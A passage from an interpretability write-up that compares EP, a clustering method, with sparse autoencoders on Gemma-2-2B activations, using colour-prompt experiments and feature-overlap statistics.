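A small experiment with EP produced this pattern in Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt was a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour, such as "40 (blue) red", and the activation came from the last token. With a loose threshold, EP found three regions, which matched the final colours perfectly. With a tighter one, it found seven, which almost perfectly matched the six ordered pairs of colours. At 29 regions, the match with the pairs was much worse, presumably because the regions had begun to separate the numbers as well.

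None of these dictionaries had regions for the colour in brackets. When yellow appeared only in brackets, it had no region of its own at any reported setting and only split the "red" and "blue" regions in two.

The distances to the other exemplars preserve some of the lost information. With three regions, the nearest exemplar matched the final colour, and the second nearest matched the colour in brackets. But these distances don't add up to the activation, so they don't measure how much of each colour it contains. Mixtures of factor analyzers also describe the variation inside each region, but they too repeat a shared concept in several regions.

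In a discussion of EP, one reader worried that happiness could be divided in the same way, with one region for happiness and sunshine and another for happiness and tasty food. Each would separate happy text from sad text, but neither would represent happiness alone. EP's developer replied that the model may have two representations of happiness, and that a method that forces them together could be imposing a human idea. That is possible, but clustering can't confirm it, because it would produce the same two regions if the model had a single happiness direction and added it to different topics.

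### Are SAEs any better?

SAEs can also merge concepts and leave out weak features. But an SAE can have dozens of latents active at once, so a weak feature can appear in the code without dominating the activation. Changes to the training loss can also reduce the merging, as Matryoshka SAEs did for absorption. Neither is possible with a method that assigns each activation to a single region.

Clustering avoids some of the SAE's faults. Every region starts with a real activation, so EP has no dead units. Every activation also gets a region, although the region may be a poor fit. The AxBench result suggests that clustering can match an SAE at finding the words, topics and kinds of text that dominate an activation, using a fraction of the compute. It loses this advantage when the concept is a minor part of a sentence about something else.

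The two methods also seem to find mostly different things. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the EP experiments compared the 100 tokens that scored highest for each region's direction with the 100 that most strongly activated each latent of an SAE. With 203 regions, about one in five had a close match among the SAE's roughly 16,000 latents. With 20,295 regions, about 11% had one, and 6.7% of the latents had a close match among the regions. The comparison ignores weaker activations, so low overlap doesn't prove that either method has missed the other's concepts.
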